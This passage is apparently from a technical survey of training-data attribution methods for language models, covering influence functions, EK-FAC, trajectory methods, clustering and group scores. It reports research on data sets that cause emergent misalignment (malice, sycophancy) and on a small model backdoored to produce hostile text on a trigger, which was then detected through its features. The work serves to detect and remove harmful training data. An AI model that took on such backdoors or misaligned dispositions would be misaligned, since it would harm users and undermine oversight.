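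The eigenvalue correction relaxes the independence assumption. A and S define a set of axes in parameter space, and K-FAC estimates the curvature along each axis as the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC instead measures the average squared gradient along each axis directly, then adds the damping term to each average. In the example layer, the axes and measured curvatures take up 5.25 times as much memory as the weights. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues had to split the matrices into smaller blocks.

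Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute, but it is done only once per model. After that, correcting a query's gradient takes only a few matrix multiplications. In tests on small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response about as well as Koh and Liang's recursion did, and ran orders of magnitude faster with several queries. Both did better than the dot product. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction and used plain K-FAC on compressed gradients.

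Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to a transformer's multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested leaving out attention in a small model and found that it lowered the accuracy measure modestly, from 0.612 to 0.523.

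### Searching the pretraining data of a 52-billion-parameter model

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Previously, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. EK-FAC made it possible to approximate the curvature with little compute, but calculating a gradient for every sequence in the pretraining data would still take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat that calculation for each query.

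*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* tries two shortcuts. The first picks 10,000 candidate sequences using TF-IDF, a formula that scores documents by the distinctive words they share with a query. This takes little computation, but it misses influential text that has little wording in common with the query. The second computes each training sequence's gradient once and compares it with many queries, because that gradient is the same whatever the query. To fit hundreds of query gradients into memory, the paper compresses each layer's gradient matrix to rank 32, with negligible error. Most of its analysis uses this second shortcut to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, which is still only a fraction of the corpus.

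The shift with model size from matching words to related ideas also appeared in queries other than those about hair clips and being shut down. One asked an AI assistant whether its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules should strike a deal, and the assistant warned of a race to the bottom. The most influential passage for the smallest model shared little with this exchange beyond the phrase "race to the bottom", while the one for the largest model discussed how to design the goals of AI agents. English passages also had more influence on Korean and Turkish translations of a query as model size grew, starting from almost none at 810 million parameters.

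For simple facts, the most influential training passages often contained the answer, even for the smallest model. In every model, a training sequence had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero.

The distribution of influence scores matters most for whether a small removal could suppress a capability. An influence of 1 would mean that one extra copy of a sequence raises the log-probability of the whole completion by 1. Grosse and colleagues plotted the scores for eight queries and found no sequence that strong for any of them. Values above 0.1 were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. That is highly concentrated, but 1% of a pretraining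 corpus is a lot of text, and much of the influence lay outside it. They concluded that these completions came from the combined effect of many sequences, but did not remove any of those sequences and retrain the model.

### Tracing the training run

All the methods so far, apart from TracIn, use only the final parameters, so they cannot distinguish an example seen on the first day of training from one seen on the last. Trajectory methods follow the effect of an example through the run. Leaving z out of step t changes the parameters slightly, and every later step shrinks or enlarges that change. For stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, and apart from a factor for the batch size, the result after T steps is

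change in φ ≈ η(t) ∇φ(θ(T))ᵀ [I − η(T−1)H(T−1)] … [I − η(t+1)H(t+1)] ∇L(z, θ(t))

where η is the learning rate and H the curvature at each step. In a direction with a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the change by 0.9. After 50 steps, only 0.5% of it remains.

Ordinary influence functions are a special case. Suppose the curvature is a constant c, and z contributes to each of K steps. The contributions then add up to

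[1 − (1 − ηc)ᴷ] / c

For a long run this approaches 1/c, the inverse curvature. But with η = 0.1, K = 100 and c = 0.01, it is 9.5, whereas 1/c is 100. The run is too short for the parameters to move all the way in such a flat direction, so stopping early has an effect similar to damping.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, built a method called SOURCE on this connection. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each one, so that a formula like the one above can replace a calculation over thousands of steps. It estimates the curvature with EK-FAC and needs only a few checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments). It can handle unfinished training and training in several stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning, whereas an ordinary influence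 function assumes that the final parameters are optimal for the data of every stage.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative exactly. They treat the whole training run as one calculation and work backwards through it, which gives the effect of slightly changing each example's weight. Saving every intermediate state would take too much storage, so the algorithm saves some and recomputes the rest. Quirke and colleagues' version can do this with computation proportional to the number of steps and storage proportional to the square root of that number. Predicting the effect of a deletion from the derivative still requires a linear approximation. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard training set-ups must be modified to achieve this.

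MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out if some training examples had been left out, with the same starting parameters and the same order of data. Keeping these fixed removes the randomness that makes leave-one-out effects hard to measure. A developer who retrains with a new random seed needs the average effect over many possible runs, and would have to estimate it by averaging MAGIC's scores over several runs.

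Each backward pass in MAGIC scores all the training data, but only for one target quantity. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reduces the computation needed for many targets by running a few passes on weighted mixtures of them and reconstructing the scores for each target. In its tests, the variant that reconstructed the scores most accurately was not the best at predicting the results of retraining.

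An exact calculation is only useful if it matches the training algorithm. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that several trajectory methods assumed stochastic gradient descent even for models trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. They measured the rank correlation between the methods' scores and the real effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected method reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. Errors also grew with the number of training steps that followed the omission, so the effects of early training data are the hardest to estimate.

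Datamodels estimate influence by fitting a simple predictor to the results of many retraining runs on random subsets of the training data, instead of computing it from gradients.

### Comparing the methods

The most common test of all these methods is the linear datamodeling score. A researcher draws random subsets S₁ to Sₘ of the training data, trains the model on each of them and records the target quantity, usually averaging over several random seeds. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores, with signs chosen so that a higher sum predicts a higher value. The linear datamodeling score for a query is the Spearman correlation, a correlation between rankings, of the predictions with the outcomes:

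LDS = Spearman( predicted values for S₁ … Sₘ, measured values for S₁ … Sₘ )

A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each between 5 and 100 times.

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models:

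| Method | What it stores | Main approximation | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients and small curvature matrices | Random projection, curvature from compressed gradients | 0.18 |
| EK-FAC | Factors and measured curvatures for each layer | Layers independent, final parameters only | 0.26 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, with EK-FAC curvature for each segment | Constant gradients and curvature within a segment | 0.39 |
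| MAGIC | Saved states from the whole run | Straight line from an exact derivative | 0.98 |

Ilyas and Engstrom had found a similar gap. When they removed random sets of 1% of the training data, their method, MAGIC, scored 0.96 for an image classifier, while existing methods scored about 0.25. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing.

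These results make MAGIC the most trustworthy choice for fine-tuning runs that a researcher can replay exactly, but they do not carry over to long runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports scores of 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on limited windows of training, where the gradient dot product scored between −0.08 and 0.21. Over a full run, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. At 0.45% per step, it would grow by a factor of about 90 after 1,000 steps and 3 × 10¹⁹ after 10,000. A quarter of the influence scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the gradient's size made them finite, but MAGIC then scored only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance with 12 subsets.

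A ranking with a low linear datamodeling score may still be useful for removal. The score is measured on random subsets, whereas someone trying to suppress a capability removes the top of the list, where the signal may be much stronger. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents for a set of facts and retrained. With the ordinary loss, the largest removal based on EK-FAC lowered accuracy by 30%, compared with 8% for TRAK and 7% for the gradient dot product. With the log-odds, the drops were 46%, 40% and 23% (the EK-FAC and dot-product figures also used only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens). Changing the loss made more difference to TRAK's result than the gap between TRAK and EK-FAC under either loss.

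In the same study, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when one document taught each invented function. When 50 differently worded documents taught each function, fewer than 10% of TRAK's top 50 results were correct. EK-FAC's accuracy fell from 70% to 45%. A capability that many documents teach is therefore harder to trace than a fact stated once.

The ranking of methods can also change with the task. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Harmful examples filled 90% to 98% of the top ten places when ranked by LESS, a gradient-similarity method that rescales gradients as Adam does, but less than 4% when ranked by a standard influence function. The experiment tested whether a method can find planted data and involved no retraining, but it suggests that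 more elaborate curvature estimates do not always help.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods. Scores agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or internal activations. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and depended on the task. Two researchers using reasonable methods could therefore remove quite different data for the same behaviour.

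Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows, particularly for filtering out dangerous biological knowledge, where accuracy matters most. But if a model was released without its intermediate checkpoints, trajectory methods can cover only the user's own fine-tuning. The remaining options for tracing a capability to the model's pretraining data are EK-FAC, projection and plain gradient similarity. Computing a linear datamodeling score for a large model would require hundreds of full pretraining runs, which nobody can afford.

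## Dividing the training data into clusters

The influence score of a single document is a weak basis for deciding what to delete, because approximation errors distort it and the effect it estimates is often close to zero. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generalized Group Data Attribution* that leaving one example out of billions is unlikely to change a model by a statistically significant amount. Removing a whole cluster has a larger effect, which is more likely to show up when the model is retrained. Grouping examples also fits the way models seem to learn. Rosser (2026) points out in *Gradient Atoms* that a model learns arithmetic because many arithmetic examples push its parameters in the same direction, not because of any one example.

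Clusters are also easier for people to judge. A developer can decide from a cluster's description whether a model needs to learn about virology, but can't decide much from a list of ten thousand scored documents. Kowal and colleagues warn that people who read the top of such a list tend to disagree with each other, miss patterns and find what they expected.

The drawback of deleting a whole cluster is that if only one document in ten supports the harmful behaviour, the removal is ten times larger than it needs to be. The members of a good cluster for this purpose therefore all affect the target quantity in a similar way, but a single score for the cluster doesn't show whether they do. A score near zero can mean that the members have little effect or that large effects cancel. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 random groups, each a tenth of the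 MNIST training images, in two by gradient and compared how the halves affected the model's loss on each of the ten digits. In one group, the halves had opposite effects on several digits. Across all the groups, the median cosine similarity between the halves' effects was −0.03, so the effects were typically almost unrelated.

### Grouping by source

The simplest way to cluster training data is by source, such as Wikipedia, GitHub or a particular web crawl. According to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of how developers choose the proportions of their training data, this is still the most common way to divide a corpus, but it is often too coarse. SlimPajama, a public corpus of 591 million documents, has only seven sources. *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models* (Peng, Zhuang et al., 2025) found that GitHub and the question-and-answer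 site StackExchange were mostly about technology, but that the two web crawls covered nearly every topic. Deleting a web crawl to remove one subject from the model would therefore remove most of the others too.

Source labels are more informative for fine-tuning data, because developers usually assemble it from smaller data sets, each meant to teach something specific. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose fine-tuning data is public. The model sometimes rejected true statements, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They traced this to a data set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent. Training with fewer of these examples made the fault rarer, and so did adding questions about real inventions with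 correct answers. Leaving out the rest of the data set also made the model less inclined to contradict people. The source label identified the right data set, but the examples most directly responsible made up only about 2% of it.

### Grouping by text embedding

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to cluster these lists is k-means. It starts with k centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts and repeats until the clusters barely change. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) starts with about 1,000 clusters, discards some and merges those whose centres are close together.

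Peng and colleagues divided SlimPajama into 10,000 clusters and had GPT-4o summarise a sample of ten documents from each. They grouped these clusters into 300 larger ones, which GPT-4o then named and merged into 12 topics. Models trained on data mixed by topic did better than models trained on data mixed by source, using the same method to set the proportions. When GPT-4o labelled documents directly, its first choice matched the cluster's topic 57% of the time, and one of its first five choices did 90% of the time. This is a weak check, since GPT-4o had also named the topics. The clusters are also large, and even the initial 10,000 average 59,000 documents each.

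Embeddings fail to separate harmful data from harmless data on the same topic. In one data set that Kowal and colleagues used, a diabetic asks about skipping insulin, and one answer warns against it while another recommends it. An embedding model would probably put the two answers close together, although they teach opposite behaviour. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) argues more generally that ordinary embeddings are not optimised for attribution, and trains an embedding model for that purpose.

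Murray and colleagues embed short descriptions instead of whole documents. A language model writes ten phrases about each prompt, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten about each response. K-means then sorts the prompt phrases into 25,000 clusters, so one example can belong to several. To trace a fault, they find the 1,000 response phrases most similar to the unwanted behaviour and count which clusters of prompt phrases occur alongside them. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unnecessary code when prompts were formal. Of the 1,000 matches for this behaviour, 831 came with prompts in elaborate, formal language. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding data set. Clustering by topic would probably not have revealed this link, but describing every document with a language model takes far more computation than embedding it.

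### Grouping by gradient

Two examples with similar gradients push the parameters in similar directions, even if the examples look different. Clustering by gradient therefore groups examples by their effect on the model. The usual procedure computes each example's gradient, compresses it with a projection and runs k-means on the results. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this method to separate examples that show different ways of solving problems. According to Rosser, the method recovers known groupings almost perfectly.

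In Rosser's own method, an example can belong to more than one cluster. He fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 5,000 instructions and responses, then used EK-FAC to rescale each example's gradient so that high-curvature directions would not dominate. He then used sparse dictionary learning to express each gradient as a combination of a few of 500 shared directions, called atoms. Each atom's cluster is the set of examples that use it, typically about 100.

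The clearest atoms corresponded to kinds of task, such as correcting grammar, simple arithmetic or answering yes or no, rather than to subjects such as science or history. This agrees with what Ruis and colleagues found about procedures, but it is a problem for removing dangerous knowledge, because a cluster of short factual answers would presumably contain both dangerous and harmless facts. Rosser also measured the average cosine similarity between the gradients of each atom's 20 strongest examples, and it exceeded 0.1 for only 43 of the 500 atoms. He describes most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures.

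The better atoms affect behaviour. Moving the model's parameters along one of them raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way lowered it to zero. But Rosser changed the parameters directly instead of removing an atom's examples and retraining, so his results don't show that deleting a cluster would have the same effect.

### Grouping by internal features

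While a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to reconstruct the original from it. The few entries that aren't zero, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or conspiracy theories. The documents that activate a feature above some threshold form a cluster, which is labelled with the feature's description.

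These clusters are easy to read, but they overlap. A document that activates five features belongs to five clusters, so adding up the scores of several clusters can count some documents more than once. The clusters also depend on the autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that an autoencoder can work well even if its features aren't reproducible, in which case a second one might divide the same data differently. Kowal and colleagues chose this approach because it was simple and efficient, and do not claim it is the best. They studied a Qwen model but took their features from a Gemma model, and the distinctions Gemma makes between texts may not be the ones that matter for what Qwen learns.

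### Scoring groups directly

The obvious way to score a cluster is to score each of its members and add up the results. Ley and colleagues get the same total with less computation. They divide the training data into k groups that don't overlap, and treat each group C as if it were one large example whose loss L(C, θ) is the sum of its members' losses:

score of C = ∇φ(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(C, θ₀)

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so scoring a group by its combined gradient gives exactly the sum of the individual scores. Computing one combined gradient for a batch of examples takes roughly as long as computing the gradient for a single example, so the running time depends on the number of groups instead of the number of examples. The speed-up stops growing when a group becomes too large to process as one batch.

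The same change works for TracIn, but it introduces an error in methods such as TRAK that estimate curvature from the training gradients. These methods square each example's gradient (or, with many parameters, take the matrix g gᵀ) and add up the results, whereas the group version squares each group's total gradient. If a model has one parameter and a group contains two examples whose gradients are both 3, the separate squares add up to 18 and the square of the total is 36. This doubling does little harm because it is the same for every pair of matching examples. But if the gradients are 3 and −3, the separate squares still add up to 18 while the square of the total is 0, so the group adds nothing to the curvature estimate. The approximation therefore needs groups whose members have similar gradients.

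Ley and colleagues compared groups formed at random with groups formed by k-means on the raw inputs, the model's internal representations or gradients. To keep the gradients low-dimensional, they took them with respect to the activations just before the output layer rather than the parameters. Grouping by gradient consistently worked best. All 64 examples in the highest-scoring gradient group had positive scores, compared with about half of the 64 in the highest-scoring random group, where the rest had negative scores.

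They then removed the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of the training data and retrained. For an image classifier, groups of up to 64 examples identified important data about as well as individual scores did, in a small fraction of the time. In another test they flipped some of the training labels and used the scores to find them. The table gives the detection score, for which 0.5 is no better than chance, and the running time for three combinations of data and method:

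| Data and method | Single examples | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, TracIn | 0.700 (558 s) | 0.704 (59 s) | 0.705 (32 s) | 0.707 (24 s) |
| MNIST images, TracIn | 0.637 (208 s) | 0.650 (18 s) | 0.642 (8 s) | 0.529 (6 s) |
| QNLI text, influence function with curvature from gradients | 0.667 (2,207 s) | 0.684 (187 s) | 0.605 (145 s) | 0.508 (135 s) |

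Groups of 16 gave most of the speed-up without losing accuracy here, although on a fourth data set the same influence function's accuracy fell from 0.604 to 0.552 at that size. With groups of 256, two of the three combinations in the table dropped almost to chance. The best group size varies between data sets, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone when the groups are too large.

Very large groups seemed to work better in one experiment. When Ley and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 75% of the QNLI data, the model's accuracy fell to 46% if they had scored examples individually, but only to 83% if they had scored them in groups of 1,024. However, they compared the groups only with individual scores, so coarse groups may have done better because removing them is more like removing data at random, which leaves a more balanced training set. The largest model they tested was BERT,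 and they leave tests with billions of examples to future work.

### Caching one answer per cluster

Someone searching for a small removal may want to compare thousands of candidate sets that overlap. Badó and Fenech (2026), in *Clustered Influence Functions*, reduce the computation this takes when each set would otherwise need its own product with the inverse Hessian. Their method has four steps:

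1. Cluster the training examples by gradient.
2. For each cluster c, take the average gradient ḡ(c) and compute r(c) = H⁻¹ ḡ(c), using a damped Gauss-Newton matrix for H.
3. Store these results.
4. For any set S, count how many of its members fall in each cluster, n(c), and add up n(c) r(c) over all the clusters.

The total approximates H⁻¹ times the sum of the gradients in S. Multiplying it by 1/n approximates the shift in the parameters when S is removed. Suppose a cluster contains two examples with gradients 2 and 4, whose average is 3. If S includes both, the estimated gradient sum is 2 × 3 = 6, which is correct. If S includes only the second, the estimate is 3 instead of 4. Using cluster averages is therefore exact for whole clusters, apart from numerical error in computing r(c), and becomes less accurate when S includes only unusual members of a cluster.

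Badó and Fenech scored 150 subsets of CIFAR-10 for three image classifiers:

| Network | Time without the cache | Time with the cache | Speed-up | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 32.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 15.3 times | 0.94 |
| AlexNet | 63.3 hours | 5.4 hours | 11.7 times | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 75.0 hours | 5.4 hours | 13.9 times | 0.75 |

With 50 clusters, the correlation for ResNet-18 rose to 0.94. More clusters improve accuracy but require more products with the inverse Hessian.

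The method is less useful for tracing a single behaviour, because Koh and Liang's approach already needs only one inverse-Hessian-vector product to score all the sets for one target quantity. The cache helps when there are many target quantities or when the parameter shift itself is of interest, as in cross-validation and data debugging, which *Clustered Influence Functions* gives as uses. The method also gives every member of a cluster the same score, so it can't pick out the few documents in a cluster that matter most.

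### A direction inside the model as the target

Good clusters are of little help if the target quantity is wrong. In the earlier example about revenge, an ordinary influence function picked up incidental topics in the model's answer. Kowal and colleagues' alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the loss on the answer with a measurement inside the model. Earlier research had found directions in a model's activations that seem to control traits such as malice ("evil" in the paper) or sycophancy. If v is such a direction and a(q; θ) is the list of activations at one layer for a query q, the target quantity is

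f(q; θ) = vᵀ a(q; θ)

This number rises as the activations move in the direction of the trait. The score of a training example z is then

score of z = ∇f(q; θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

This is the ordinary formula with f as the target quantity φ. Removing an example that promotes the trait should lower f, so such examples get negative scores under the sign convention used here. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's five worst responses, as rated by a judge, as queries and averaged their gradients. Using only the worst response made little difference. They estimated H with EK-FAC on the model's attention layers, which worked about as well as using the multilayer perceptron layers and needed much less memory.

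Concept Influence takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues derived two cheaper versions of it. By the chain rule, both gradients in the formula pass through the activations. If J(q) and J(z) list how the activations change with each parameter, and d(z) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, then leaving out the Hessian gives

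vᵀ J(q) J(z)ᵀ d(z)

Replacing J(q) J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix leaves vᵀ d(z), and the query disappears from the formula altogether. Training moves the activations against d(z), towards those that go with the training response. The next step approximates this movement by comparing the training response y to a prompt x with the response y′ that the model would have given anyway. The result is a score that researchers already used, called Projection Difference:

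vᵀ [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a high score marks an example that promotes the trait. Generating all the responses y′ takes time, and the simplest version, Vector Filter, leaves them out:

vᵀ a(x, y)

For 1,000 training examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds and Projection Difference took 142. An ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. The two faster methods can also score data before any fine-tuning, because they need only the original model. But the derivation gives no bound on the error from replacing J(q) J(z)ᵀ with the identity. Vector Filter also gives high scores to text the model would have written anyway, even though the model would learn little from it.

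### Filtering four misalignment data sets

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on four data sets that cause emergent misalignment: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure computer code and wrong answers to school maths problems. In each set, half the examples were harmful or wrong and half were normal. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass through the data and ranked the examples with each method. They then removed the examples at the top or bottom of the ranking and fine-tuned again. A language model scored the results for malice and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

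Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting where fine-tuning had caused it. Concept Influence always beat ordinary influence functions, and for malice in the Qwen model it was the best method on all four data sets. But Projection Difference reduced sycophancy in Qwen more on the opinions and medical data, perhaps because the model was already somewhat sycophantic and Projection Difference measures only what the data would add. For Llama, the simple Vector Filter worked well. The methods that need less compute were least reliable when the training data looked nothing like the behaviour. On the maths data, for example, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made Qwen malicious.

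Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples ranked as most harmful could produce a more malicious model than training on the full data set. For insecure code, the malice score rose from about 1 to about 10. So a small part of the data can be enough to produce the behaviour. Removing that part might not suppress it, though, because the remaining harmful examples might be enough too. These experiments also give little evidence about how small a removal could suppress the behaviour, because half of each data set was harmful.

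The two gradient-based methods often disagreed about individual examples, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the data sets. Concept Influence agreed more closely with the methods that use the same direction but need less compute. The choice of target quantity therefore affected the ranking at least as much as the choice between gradients and activations.

### Removing whole clusters

Kowal and colleagues repeated the filtering on the opinions data with clusters from the sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by influence and removed every example belonging to the top feature, then the next, until they had removed a chosen share of the data. They then fine-tuned Qwen again. Ranking the clusters by Concept Influence reduced malice more than ranking them by ordinary influence functions. The gap was widest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

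These removals are so large partly because the clusters overlap. The top 20% of features by Concept Influence covered about 70% of the training examples, compared with about 50% for ordinary influence functions. Since only half the examples were misaligned, removing all of those clusters must have deleted many normal examples. Kowal and colleagues suggest that filtering by cluster may be more robust than filtering by example, but this experiment does not show this because it compared two ways of ranking clusters.

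The examples contributing to the top features under Concept Influence came almost entirely from the misaligned half of the data. The highest-ranked feature, which concerned slavery and race relations, had an influence score nearly 2,000 times that of the top feature for ordinary influence functions, but this ratio means little because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss.

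In a smaller experiment, Kowal and colleagues used features to help find harmful data without specifying the behaviour in advance. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then used crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders that reads several layers at once, to look for features that had changed with both the new data and the new model. Ranking the training data by influence on these features separated examples with the trigger from those without it, with an average precision of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for chance. They didn't need to know the trigger, but half of the data contained it, so the test was much easier than finding a few poisoned documents in a large corpus.

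### Filtering ordinary assistant data

The final test used OASST1, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote to train assistants, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 base model on the English part and measured malice as before, along with the ability to follow instructions over several turns. They then ranked the data by estimated contribution to malice and trained on only the safest part:

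| Training data | Capability score | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38 | about 0.5 |
| All of OASST1 (English) | 67 | about 2.3 |
| Safest 5% according to Vector Filter | 67 | 0.8 |

Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, gave the best result. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when very little of the data was kept, though the difference was within the margin of error, and it did better when more than 10% was kept.

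Getting the full capability with about a sixth of the added harm is a good result for a developer, but it came from discarding 95% of the data, not from a small removal. Training on any 5% of the data would probably leave the model closer to its original harm score, so part of the improvement may come from using less data rather than from choosing it well. The harm was also slight to begin with, at 2.3 out of 100, and it was a disposition to be malicious, so the experiment did not test whether filtering can remove a capability.

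## How accurately summed scores predict the removal of a cluster

The usual score for a cluster is the sum of its members' influence scores. Once every example has a score, estimating the effect of removing any cluster takes only addition. But summing is valid only if removing one member doesn't change the effect of removing another, which isn't true even for the mean of four numbers.

### Removing two numbers from four

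In the earlier example, the training data were 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model was their mean, 4. The influence function predicted a shift of −1.5 from removing the 10 and +0.25 from removing the 3, so the sum predicts −1.25 for removing both. The mean of the remaining 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true shift is −2.5, twice the prediction.

The sum also gets the direction of the 3's effect wrong. The scores predict that removing the 3 along with the 10 shrinks the change in the mean from −1.5 to −1.25, but it actually enlarges the change from −2 to −2.5. The 3 pulls the mean down while the 10 is present, but removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, and the 3 then pulls it up. Even exact leave-one-out effects would not fix this, because they are −2 and +0.33, which add up to −1.67 instead of −2.5.

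The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let S be the group of k examples to remove, and gᵢ the gradient of example i at the original minimum. All n gradients add up to zero there, so the gradients of the remaining examples add up to minus the total for S. Each remaining example has a curvature of 1, so a shift of Δ adds (n − k)Δ to their combined gradient. At the new minimum that combined gradient is zero:

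(n − k) Δ − Σ gᵢ = 0, so Δ = Σ gᵢ / (n − k)

where the sums run over S. The summed scores predict Σ gᵢ / n. The true shift is therefore n/(n − k) times the prediction, which is 2 when k = 2 and n = 4.

This factor depends only on the size of the group, so in this model the sums rank groups of equal size correctly but can misorder groups of different sizes. Here they predict a larger shift from removing the 10 alone than from removing both the 3 and the 10.

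### When curvature differs between examples

In most models, some examples contribute more curvature than others. If Hᵢ is the curvature matrix of example i, and H is still the average over all n examples, the same reasoning gives

Δ ≈ (1/n) [H − (1/n) Σ Hᵢ]⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

This is a Newton step, a single step of Newton's optimisation method on the remaining data. It is exact when the loss is quadratic. For other losses it is an approximation, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. Compared with the summed prediction, the number n/(n − k) has become a matrix:

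[I − H⁻¹ (1/n) Σ Hᵢ]⁻¹

The matrix can stretch the predicted shift more in some directions than in others, which also changes the shift's overall direction. In the simplest case, the matrix scales each direction independently. If a group supplies a share s of the curvature in one direction, the predicted shift in that direction is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). This factor is 1.01 for a share of 1% and 10 for a share of 90%.

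A cluster can be a tiny part of the training data and still supply most of the curvature in a few directions, if little other data constrains the model there. The summed scores would then badly understate the effect of removing the cluster. This could matter for rare capabilities, since anyone looking for a small removal hopes to find a cluster that is almost the only source of a skill.

The Newton step needs a new matrix inverse for every group, so using it to compare many candidate clusters in a large model takes too much computation.

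### How well sums work in logistic regression

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared summed scores with retraining in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regressions on five data sets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, pictures of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about whether a chemical causes a disease. For each data set, they formed up to 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group.

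They formed the groups in seven ways, mostly chosen to make the sums fail:

- examples with similar values of one feature
- clusters by features
- clusters by gradient
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole data set
- examples with large positive influence on a test example's loss
- examples with large negative influence on it

The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison. The predictions usually had the right sign, but their sizes were often far off. They were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. This exception makes sense because the loss curve bends upwards, so a straight line understates rises and overstates falls. Removing a cluster to raise the loss on a harmful answer therefore tends to have a larger effect than predicted.

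The summed scores also worked for groups that were not constructed for the test. In the chemical data, 28 simple rules had supplied the labels, and the summed scores perfectly ranked the effects of removing each rule's examples. In MultiNLI, a set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, the groups were the examples written by each of 380 crowdworkers, and the correlations between the summed scores and the actual effects were 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the worker's influence.

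To explain the errors, Koh and colleagues compared both the sums and the actual effects with the Newton step. It matched retraining closely in most settings, so most of the error in the sums came from ignoring the curvature that disappears with the group. For k copies of a single example in a two-class model, they derived the factor between the sum and the Newton step:

1 / (1 − kv)

Here v is the leverage of one copy, which generalises the quantity in Cook's formula. For the mean, v = 1/n, so the factor is again n/(n − k). The factor is never below 1, and a penalty on large parameters limits its size. Accordingly, the correlations generally rose when the training penalty was stronger.

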